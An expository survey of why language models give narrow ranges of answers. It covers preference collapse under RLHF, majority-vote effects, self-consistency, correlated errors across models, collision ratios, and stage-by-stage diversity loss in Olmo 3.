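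### Preference collapse

Raters often disagree, and a model could in principle reflect their disagreement. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that standard RLHF has a built-in tendency not to. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model almost ignores the minority's preference. In their hypothetical example of a milder case, people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but a model expresses a preference of 90 to 10. With β = 1, the target multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's odds, so 70/30 becomes 90/10 if the reference model already favours apples by about 79 to 21. A reference model with no preference would give exactly 70/30. One that favoured oranges by 80 to 20 would leave oranges ahead by about 63 to 37, even though most raters prefer apples.

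Xiao and colleagues therefore trace the bias to the reference model, and say it would remain even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. But their main results assume β = 1, and developers usually set it far lower. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They show that when there are two possible answers, the target raises each one's share of the raters' preferences to the power 1/β. If the reference model has no preference and β is 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% for the majority's choice. A 70/30 split becomes 99.98%, well above the 90% in the example about apples, which corresponds to a β of about 0.39.

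Direct measurements of preference collapse are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and drew pairs of answers to the same prompts. The reference models usually gave nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were more moderate. But each extra token lowers the probability of a whole answer, so two answers of different lengths usually have very different probabilities. The researchers suspect that these length differences explain much of the pattern. Their result concerns particular strings of text and provides little evidence about whether minority opinions disappear from a model's answers.

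Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The doctor often had the same name from one story to the next. The people who rated the training data probably had no strong views on doctors' names, but the theory predicts this kind of result because it applies equally to trivial and considered preferences.

Amplifying the majority is not always a fault, though. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. If they are right, favouring the majority's choice cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues' method can be set to match the raters' proportions exactly, but they got the best results from a setting between that and the standard objective.

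What raters prefer also differs from what people would write. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an essay in favour of apples when they see it beside one in favour of oranges. Some of them may just have found that essay better written, so the share of people who would have written in favour of apples may not be 70%. A model that matched the raters' preferences perfectly could therefore still misrepresent the spread of opinion.

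### How far real training gets

These derivations describe the end point of training for a model flexible enough to reach it. Real training stops earlier, sometimes on purpose, and Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as one way OpenAI apparently limits the bias. A model whose training stops partway may be far less concentrated than that end point, so a figure such as 99.9999% describes the training objective and doesn't predict how any actual chatbot will behave. Janus found that even text-davinci-002 gave varied answers to some prompts.

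Stopping training early does not guarantee proportionally less narrowing, because the training process can add its own bias on the way to its target. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse this process in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, for training that maximises the reward alone. In their simplified model, each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its current value times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average. Suppose A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, with probabilities of 60% and 30%, while C is wrong and earns 0, with a probability of 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so the rewards of A and B both exceed it by 0.1. A's probability therefore grows at a rate of 0.06 and B's at 0.03, which widens A's lead although the two answers are equally good. The lead grows more slowly as C disappears, because the rewards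 of A and B then barely exceed the average.

This need not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' result that equal rewards leave the ratios unchanged, because their result describes the end point of training with a KL penalty, which pulls the ratios back toward those of the reference model. Sinha and colleagues treat the penalty as a restraint that developers have to tune carefully. In one of their experiments, a program trained with a standard algorithm to move around a grid with several equally rewarded regions concentrated on just one, even though the setup included an incentive to explore. Moving around a grid is very different from explaining a war, as a chatbot might, but the experiment shows that equal rewards don't guarantee a spread of answers in practice.

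Researchers also disagree about the role of the KL divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL divergence being mode-seeking, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target distribution. Both could be right about different stages of training, since a model that has not yet matched its target may still give too little probability to parts of it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a protection against mode collapse, arguing that every answer with some probability in the reference model keeps some in the target. That is true, but an answer with a probability of 0.0001% will almost never appear.

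### Sharpening an existing favourite

The typicality formula raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, so it can strengthen a preference among equally good answers but not create one. If the reference model gives three such answers a third each, they stay at a third each for any value of γ, but if it gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, the first answer gains. Pretraining is an obvious source of the initial imbalance. The two views are therefore compatible, with pretraining largely determining which answer a model favours and post-training determining how strongly. This fits the finding of Fortier and colleagues that largely the same requests drew the most uniform answers before and after the later stages of training.

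The combination does not cover every case. Differences in reward can promote an answer the base model did not favour, as the simulation with two good answers shows. Text-davinci-002's preference for 97 also did not come from davinci. In addition, the reference model in RLHF is usually the instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. If instruction tuning has already changed which answers the model favours, the KL penalty preserves the new favourites, while the raters' typicality bias may still pull toward wording that is common in text generally.

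Even where the formula holds exactly, it favours the most likely wording, which may not express the most common idea. Suppose a base model gives one explanation of an event 60% of the time, in six wordings with a probability of 10% each, and another explanation 40% of the time, in two wordings with a probability of 20% each. With γ = 2 and equal quality, the first explanation falls to 43% and the second rises to 57%, because the second's probability is split among fewer wordings.

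## The view that favouring common answers is often useful

A third view is that favouring common answers often makes a model better. People who get a question wrong may give many different wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even if most people miss it. In such cases, a model that reproduced the proportions in its training text would repeat these mistakes as often as people make them, while one that amplified the most common answer would leave most of them out.

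### Independent mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic mathematics in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If p is above 50%, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and adding voters brings its accuracy closer to 100%. With three voters, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 65% when p is 60%.

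Now suppose the voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but half of the questions involve a misconception they share. Each voter is right 40% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest.

| Number of voters | Majority's accuracy with independent mistakes | Majority's accuracy with the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
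| 101 | 98% | 51% |

When voters share the misconception, a majority of 101 does worse than a single voter, because it gets almost all the ordinary questions right but almost all the misleading ones wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, in a very large group, the majority is wrong as often as a shared cause pushes each voter's accuracy below one half. If a shared influence never pushes accuracy that low, the majority still approaches the truth as the group grows, but more slowly.

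Among people, common answers are sometimes reliable and sometimes wrong. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, following the majority of several independent dermatologists can give more accurate cancer diagnoses than following the best one. But Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because they know it as a large and historic city, although the capital is Harrisburg.

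### Chess at low temperature

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a model's output can amount to such a vote even when nobody asks for one. They trained three versions of ChessFormer, a small model that predicts text, on written records of games from lichess.org, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost the same as greedy decoding, the first two versions reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The paper calls this transcendence. The ratings come from 300 games per model against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength.

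The paper also proves that a temperature of 1 cannot achieve transcendence if every player contributes equally to the data. A model that has learned the proportions perfectly then plays as if it picked a player at random for each move. Its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which cannot exceed the best player's score. A low enough temperature does achieve transcendence if and only if always choosing the most likely move would beat the best player. For example, if three players each blunder in a different one of three positions, sampling in proportion gives the good move two times out of three, while choosing the most common move gives it every time.

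In the version trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that the model was avoiding occasional blunders.

The version trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. As this explanation requires, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher cap, but they had only three models to test it on. They also describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find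 solutions beyond human experts.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea to written facts. They simulated 100 experts on a fictional world, each with only 20% of the facts right, and trained GPT-2 on text generated from their beliefs. With greedy decoding, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. A group of such poor experts can be accurate collectively because their errors are scattered over many wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common with about 20 votes out of 100.

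The errors in that experiment were independent by design, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because experts then supply most of the text on their own subjects. In a second simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own fields. How closely the web resembles this probably depends on the subject. Lawyers may well write most of the text about contract law, but doctors are much less likely to write most of the text about diets.

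### Voting over a model's own answers

Self-consistency applies the same idea to a single model. The user samples many worked solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested it on grade-school math problems with Google's PaLM-540B. Greedy decoding solved 56.5% of the problems, and a vote over 40 samples solved 74.4%. The researchers propose that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers.

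Unlike greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, the vote counts all the lines of reasoning that end in the same answer, however they are worded. The gain from 56.5% to 74.4% therefore supports favouring the most common answer, but it isn't evidence for favouring the most common wording.

The samples in the vote all come from one model, so they share its misconceptions. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never give the right answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect on 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7%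 for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the chance of a correct answer rose a great deal on a few questions.

These results come from small models on hard questions. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so voting has fewer to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that voting over 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of math problems from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost.

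A model that nearly always gives the same answer isn't necessarily reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement sets. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate. Ding notes that this is consistent with post-training having concentrated the larger model's probabilities without making it more accurate, but did not test the cause. If that is the cause, the concentration amplified some errors as well as removing others.

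### Mistakes that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so consulting several does not fully restore the independence that a single model lacks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

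*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a case close to the 60% example above. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each made trading calls. Three independent voters with the same accuracy would reach a correct majority 64.9% of the time, but the models' majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

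In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weaker models could lower the vote's accuracy below the best model's even if their errors were independent, but shared errors were part of the problem here, because the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

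In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong. All 67 models in Chen's test failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Chen concludes that the benefit of combining models comes from including models that fail on different questions.

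### Diversity among acceptable answers

The third view relies on a different argument for the many requests that have more than one good answer. A model can produce varied output by producing a lot of bad output, so Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only the variety among acceptable answers. They gave models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was acceptable if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as different if they gave different results on at least one input.

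The ranking of the models depended on whether the measure took quality into account. On a standard embedding-based measure, preference-tuned models were less diverse than base models by 2.3 standard deviations. On the measure that counted only acceptable programs, they were more diverse than base models by 1.3 standard deviations, and also more diverse than models with instruction tuning alone. Suppose a base model writes 8 working programs out of 32, all different, while a tuned model writes 28 that do 14 different things. The tuned model produces 14 distinct working programs to the base model's 8, although half of its working programs are duplicates.

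Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning removed errors but also made the acceptable programs more repetitive than those from instruction-tuned models. Someone who wants a few working ideas from 32 attempts is better off with a preference-tuned model, but someone who can easily filter out failures may prefer a base model and more attempts.

The result for stories is less certain. Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score stories written from 100 creative writing prompts for quality and similarity. For each pair of stories, they multiplied the two quality scores together, then multiplied the result by one minus the similarity. Two stories with quality scores of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.6 get 0.32, while two with quality scores of 0.5 each and a similarity of 0.3 get 0.18. Preference-tuned models scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than base models on this measure,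 but 4.6 lower before the adjustment for quality. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much quality should count and on scores from GPT-4.1-mini, which is itself a chatbot.

Some of the narrowness that researchers report may also be an artefact of measurement, for instance when a study doesn't compare models with people doing the same task.

### Questions without a right answer

The argument from independent mistakes applies only to questions that have a right answer. If 70% of people want to close a street to cars and 30% don't, the 30% have not made an error that a vote should remove. A less common metaphor isn't an error either, and the same is largely true of explanations that emphasise different causes of the same event. A model that always gives the majority's opinion may suit someone who asks what most people think, but it is useless as a set of synthetic respondents, because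 their purpose is to show how opinion divides.

Concentration can also do harm when many organisations rely on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, about 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case their low rankings were correct. But an applicant whom one model underrates has little chance of an interview elsewhere if the other models make the same mistake.

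### Where the three views part

The three views overlap, and much of the disagreement between them is about five questions. One is whether models come to favour common answers during pretraining or in later stages of training. Another is whether models give a narrower range of answers than people given the same task. In some cases, supporters of the third view doubt that they do.

The comparison with a vote assumes that a model's most frequent answer is also the most common one among people, so it doesn't hold where the two differ. For explanations and arguments, it also matters whether models can depart from familiar reasoning when a problem calls for something less usual. If a different prompt or setting can still bring out rare answers, a narrow set of default answers does much less harm than if training has erased the alternatives.

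## At which stage of training the common answers gain weight

To find out when a model comes to favour common answers, researchers can compare the model with the text it learned from, or compare versions of it from successive stages of training. The first comparison requires knowing how often each answer occurs in the text. Nobody can list and count every explanation of a war on the web, so the most exact evidence comes from small models trained on artificial languages.

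### The collision ratio

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures spread by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If the target distribution is 70% "yes" and 30% "no", its collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For a model that answers 90/10, it is 0.82. The collision ratio is the model's figure divided by the target's, here 1.41. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more concentrated than the target's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more dispersed.

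Like the effective number, the ratio does not depend on which answer is common, so a model that reverses the 70/30 split to 30/70 still has a perfect ratio of 1.

A model can become too concentrated simply because it saw too few examples. Suppose three answers are equally common among people, and the training text contains the question six times. The counts will often be uneven, such as 4, 1 and 1, and a model that copied those counts would have a ratio of 1.5. The average over all possible samples is 1.33. For a model that stores the proportions it has seen, Skobelev and colleagues give the general formula as

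average collision ratio = 1 + (N − 1)/n,

where N is the effective number of answers (the 1/Σp² version) and n is the number of examples. With 100 examples, a 70/30 question has an average ratio of 1.007, which is negligible. A choice among the equivalent of 177 equally common continuations has a ratio of 2.76.

This kind of concentration does not favour the common answer. In the example with three answers, each is equally likely to be the one that turns up four times. With a 70/30 question, the average share of "yes" over many samples is still 70%. But a developer trains on only one sample, so the same accident affects everyone who uses the model. Firms that train on much the same web text could share that accident.

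### Ten thousand small models for each language

A neural network does not keep a separate count for every context, so the formula is only a rough guide to its behavior. To see what happens in practice, Skobelev and colleagues built two artificial languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next token. On each language they trained 10,000 small GPT models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. Every model had its own random sample of text and its own starting point, so the researchers could separate the average error from the differences between runs.

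If p is the true distribution in some context, C(p) is its collision probability and b is the average model's error, the average collision ratio exceeds 1 by

(variance between runs + |b|² + 2 p·b) / C(p).

The first two terms can never be negative, so they can only increase concentration. The last term is positive when the average model gives too much probability to the language's likely tokens, and negative when it gives them too little. It is therefore the closest of the three to a bias toward common answers.

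The first language had 1,024 tokens, and each next token depended on the 16 before it. The models had about 6 million parameters, enough to represent the language exactly. Before training, they spread their probability so widely that two samples matched only about a quarter as often as they should. Models trained on the smallest samples, of around 32,000 sequences, were still too dispersed. Most of the larger sample sizes, which went up to a million sequences, produced models that were too concentrated. Yet the last term was negative at every sample size, so even the overly concentrated models gave the language's likely tokens too little probability on average, and their excess concentration did not come from amplifying the common tokens.

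Before training the models on the second language, the researchers deliberately biased each one by teaching it to put its probability on the language's 32 most common tokens, whatever the context. This gave a collision ratio of 5.2. After 500 training sequences, the ratio was still 4.5, but mostly because different runs had settled on different tokens. By then, the average model gave the likely tokens slightly too little probability. Between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, it gave them too much again, but this accounted for at most 31% of the excess concentration.

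These results offer a possible mechanism for the first view, since ordinary next-token training can narrow a model's answers without ratings or rewards. But the narrowing is strongest when examples are scarce and there are many possible continuations, and it does not reliably favour the most common one, which limits what the mechanism can explain. In human text, a common explanation may be easier to learn because it resembles other explanations, but this experiment could not show that because its languages were random rules without meaning.

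Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence, the quantity that next-token training reduces. For the 70/30 question and the 90/10 model, the divergence is 0.15, its square root is 0.39, and the actual gap is 0.24. A model whose loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore have nearly the right spread.

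This guarantee is weak for long texts. The divergence adds up over the tokens, and once it reaches 1, the bound allows any gap. An error of 0.01 per token reaches that point in 100 tokens. Small errors can also compound. In one of the paper's simplified examples, a collision ratio of about 1.1 at each of 50 choices makes an identical repetition of the whole text 112 times as likely as it should be.

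### Fine-tuning on people's answers

With enough examples, instruction tuning should also reproduce the proportions in its data. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four chatbots with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The paper calls them base models, but their developers had already tuned them to follow instructions. They trained a small add-on for each model on individual survey answers from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt listed a person's characteristics, such as age, sex, region and education, and asked the model to choose an answer.

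Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 answers, the ratios for all four models were within 10% of the right value on all three surveys. The proportions of the models' answers also moved closer to the right ones. With all the data, the median total variation distance fell from between 32% and 76% to between 6% and 11%.

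Training on a small amount of data could increase a model's bias toward common answers. The smaller Qwen model began with a ratio of almost exactly 1 on the General Social Survey, and early training raised the ratio to 2.2 before it fell back toward 1. This fits the theory that scarce examples cause concentration and suggests that a modest tuning set can narrow a model's answers even if people wrote every example.

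The researchers kept some respondents out of the training data but tested the models on the same questions used in training. The result therefore shows that supervised training can teach a model known proportions of answers, but not that the model would correctly estimate how opinion divides on a new question.

They repeated the experiment with programs people had written for coding contests, comparing the programs' structure because identical programs are rare. On problems they could score both before and after training, the four median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before training and from 0.92 to 1.00 after it. Two models started out more varied than people, but only 13.5% of one model's initial outputs were valid Python, and the measure ignores the rest.

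Supervised training on examples therefore does not inherently favor the common answer. When it makes a model's answers less varied, the likely cause is that the examples were too few or too similar to one another. Developers now take most of their examples from other models, so there is a serious possibility that the examples are too similar.

### What calibration reveals about base models

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers have to use less direct tests. One test measures calibration, for example whether the answers a model gives 70% of the time are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models are well calibrated on factual questions when the test groups sampled answers by meaning, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning breaks this calibration.

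This supports the second view, because a base model that greatly exaggerated its most likely answers would be overconfident. But calibration measures whether a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct, not how often people give them. If 40% of people know the capital of a distant country, a model that names it 95% of the time and is right on 95% of such questions is well calibrated, but it does not reproduce people's answers in proportion.

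Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use the word "shape" differently and say a model has the right shape if it gives every valid answer the same probability. They examined 14 models, partly on tasks with a complete list of valid answers, such as naming a random US state or giving a few random digits. When Olmo 3 7B Instruct had to produce three random digits, a few sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. When asked for a random state, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranked the valid tokens above all the others but did not spread its probability evenly over them.

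The paper also proves that uneven probabilities at each step have a large effect on longer answers. The proof uses a simplified model in which probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If such a model almost never gives an invalid answer, its effective range of answers is at most about half the valid range at each step, and so at most about an eighth after three steps.

These findings give little evidence about whether models reproduce their training text. People asked for a random number between 1 and 10 often say 7, so a model that copied them perfectly would fail a test that expects equal probabilities. The clearest examples also come from post-trained models. Banayeeanzade and colleagues included some pretrained-only models when they compared how well models rank valid tokens above invalid ones, but they leave open which stage of training causes the uneven probabilities.

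One of their examples is hard to explain by copying at any stage of training. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile. Valparaíso seems very unlikely to be the city people write about most, or the one most of them would name, so this looks like displacement.

### The gap between base and tuned models

Three earlier studies found that tuned models usually give a narrower range of answers than base models or less heavily tuned ones. Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF directly. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the study found that RLHF reduced the variety of summaries, both among answers to the same request and across different requests, but had no meaningful effect on variety when the task was to follow general instructions.

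*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) states its conclusion in its title. According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, tuned models strongly prefer 7 when asked for a random number. When these models produce a sequence of numbers, the most common result has no repeats, which is rare in truly random sequences. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) simulated groups of individuals and found that models with preference training generally showed less diversity than models with only instruction tuning, and that none matched the diversity of people.

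A finished chatbot has gone through several more rounds of training than its base model, so comparing the two cannot show which round narrowed the answers. Hu and colleagues cite the NoveltyBench benchmark as evidence that every stage of tuning narrows the answers further. A more detailed study of Olmo 3 found a less regular pattern.

### Two versions of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that share a base model. Three come from the Think line, which learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Six others went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The 15 sets of prompts covered summaries, programs, math, general requests, stories and contested topics. For each prompt, the researchers sampled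 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

Their main measure is the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. They removed the Think models' written reasoning first, so the measure covers only final answers. The table gives the average distance after each stage as a share of the base model's.

| Stage just completed | Think | Instruct |
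|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference optimisation | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in instruction tuning and changed little afterwards. Instruct lost 38% by the end of instruction tuning and another 23 percentage points in preference optimisation, so the two lines ended with similar diversity. Another of the paper's measures, an effective number of distinct meanings among the 16 answers, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in both.

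The figure of 38% for Instruct needs some care because Olmo 3's developers started Instruct's instruction tuning from Think, after Think's own instruction tuning, rather than from the base model. The spread therefore fell from 100% to 38% and then rose to 62% when the developers trained the model on a different set of examples. Instruction tuning can evidently widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it.

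Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the sources of the training examples. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. This agrees with the survey experiments, in which supervised training moved models toward the spread of answers in the training data. But the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as the long reasoning in Think's and the calls to software tools in Instruct's. A firmer test would keep the requests and the style the same and vary only the number of models that wrote the answers.

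The loss in preference optimisation is harder to attribute to human raters. The pairs used for Instruct mostly contrasted outputs from stronger and weaker models, and GPT judged additional pairs. Human raters' preference for familiar text therefore could not have caused the loss directly, though GPT may have learned a similar preference from people.

The researchers also had the Think models answer without reasoning first, to check whether the reasoning caused the narrowing. On most tasks this changed the spread of answers little, and the paper concludes that the narrowing is in the model's parameters and not in the format of its output. Summaries were a clear exception. Their spread roughly doubled on all three sets of prompts, but their quality also fell sharply, so the extra variety may not have been useful.

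Temperature explains little of the gap between the base and tuned models. The base model's average distance was 0.37 at its developers' recommended settings and 0.32 at the study's settings. The tuned models' averages were 0.12 and 0.11.

### Reinforcement learning on its own

The six models that went through reinforcement learning without instruction tuning or preference optimisation kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they improved much less than the finished Think model. On a set of grade-school math problems, they were right between 50% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. Their diversity therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because training that changes a model only slightly can do little to narrow its answers.

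Some individual losses were also larger than the average. One of these models, trained on a mixture of rewards for general use, kept only about half of the base model's diversity on Alpaca, a set of general requests. Graders preferred it to the base model in 77% of comparisons. A version trained only on math kept 97% of the diversity on the same requests, but graders preferred it just 53% of the time.

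Reinforcement learning also had opposite effects in the two main lines, although the developers used the same method in both. In Think, it slightly increased diversity on average. In Instruct, preference optimisation had increased the spread of answers to the grade-school math problems, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. This reduction fits Sinha and colleagues' argument that equal rewards can still favour whichever answer is already most common. On the same problems, the reward had almost no effect in Think, perhaps because its answers were already very similar.

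### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

Some of the base model's varied answers were mistakes. On the grade-school math problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%, so post-training that made the model favor its most common answer would also have removed many errors. For the finished Think model, this kind of voting raised accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

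Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among the correct answers alone. If tuning had only removed errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model on four tasks. The last column is the drop in diversity among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
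|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper attributes 83% of the fall on IFEval and 38% of the fall on MBPP to real narrowing. Its printed averages imply higher shares, as the table shows, with 95% and 65% for the finished Think model. The order of the tasks is the same either way. When a request leaves a lot of freedom, such as one for a short text that must follow a few rules, nearly all the lost variety was among acceptable answers. On HumanEval, most of the lost variety was among programs that failed.

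The corrected comparison is still imperfect because it only includes prompts that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model had fewer of these, presumably the easier ones. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the comparison understates how varied the base model's correct answers would be on the other prompts. The embeddings are also poor at telling programs apart. On a measure of program structure instead, the average distance between correct MBPP solutions fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

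This is consistent with Shypula and colleagues' finding that preference-tuned models write more distinct working programs than base models, because many more of a tuned model's programs work.

### Similar meanings in varied words

On open-ended tasks, the tuned models' answers became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. From the base model to Think, the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for the variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The pattern was similar for conversations about contested topics. But on math and programming tasks, the variety of wording generally fell too.

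The base model's low score for wording may be partly due to repetition, since the measure counts distinct phrases and a base model can get stuck repeating itself. Even so, sharpening alone doesn't easily explain the result. Sharpening raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which favours its most likely strings of words and should make the wording more uniform. The tuned model's more varied wording suggests that instruction tuning taught it a new way of writing, with a narrower range of content.

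The tuned stories were also better according to GPT-4.1-mini, which chose both finished models' stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. This training helps a reader who wants one story, but someone who reads 16 will notice how similar they are.

### Contested topics

A loss of variety is more worrying on contested questions, where there are no errors to remove. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes value-laden and controversial subjects, both finished models kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. Think kept 21% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions but do have right answers.

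It isn't clear that Think lost more on contested subjects than on others. Karouzos and colleagues say that value-laden tasks suffered the steepest losses, but Think kept only 20% on one-sentence news summaries, which call for little range of opinion, and 52% on WildBench, the other set of prompts they class as value-laden.

It is also unclear whether the models lost opinions or only variety in how they approach a subject. Two essays that discuss the same considerations in the same order can have similar embeddings even if they reach opposite conclusions. The researchers therefore used a second program to judge whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, while Instruct's agreed slightly more often. This measure does not show whether contradictions reflect a real range of opinions or simple inconsistency,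 or which opinions disappeared.

### How a narrow answer can hide in a varied base model

Fortier and colleagues argue that the narrowing is already present in the base model, even though the base model's answers are much more varied. In their tests with metaphors, an opening typical of a chatbot was enough to narrow a base model's answers. A simple calculation shows how both findings can be true.

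Suppose a base model treats a request for a metaphor about time as the start of a poem, a song, a school essay or a helpful reply, each with a probability of 25%. In each kind of text, a different image appears 80% of the time, and the other three share the remaining 20% equally. Overall, each image has a probability of 25%, so the effective number of images is 4. If instruction tuning makes the model always write a helpful reply but leaves the probabilities within each kind of text unchanged, one image rises to 80% and the effective number falls to about 2.

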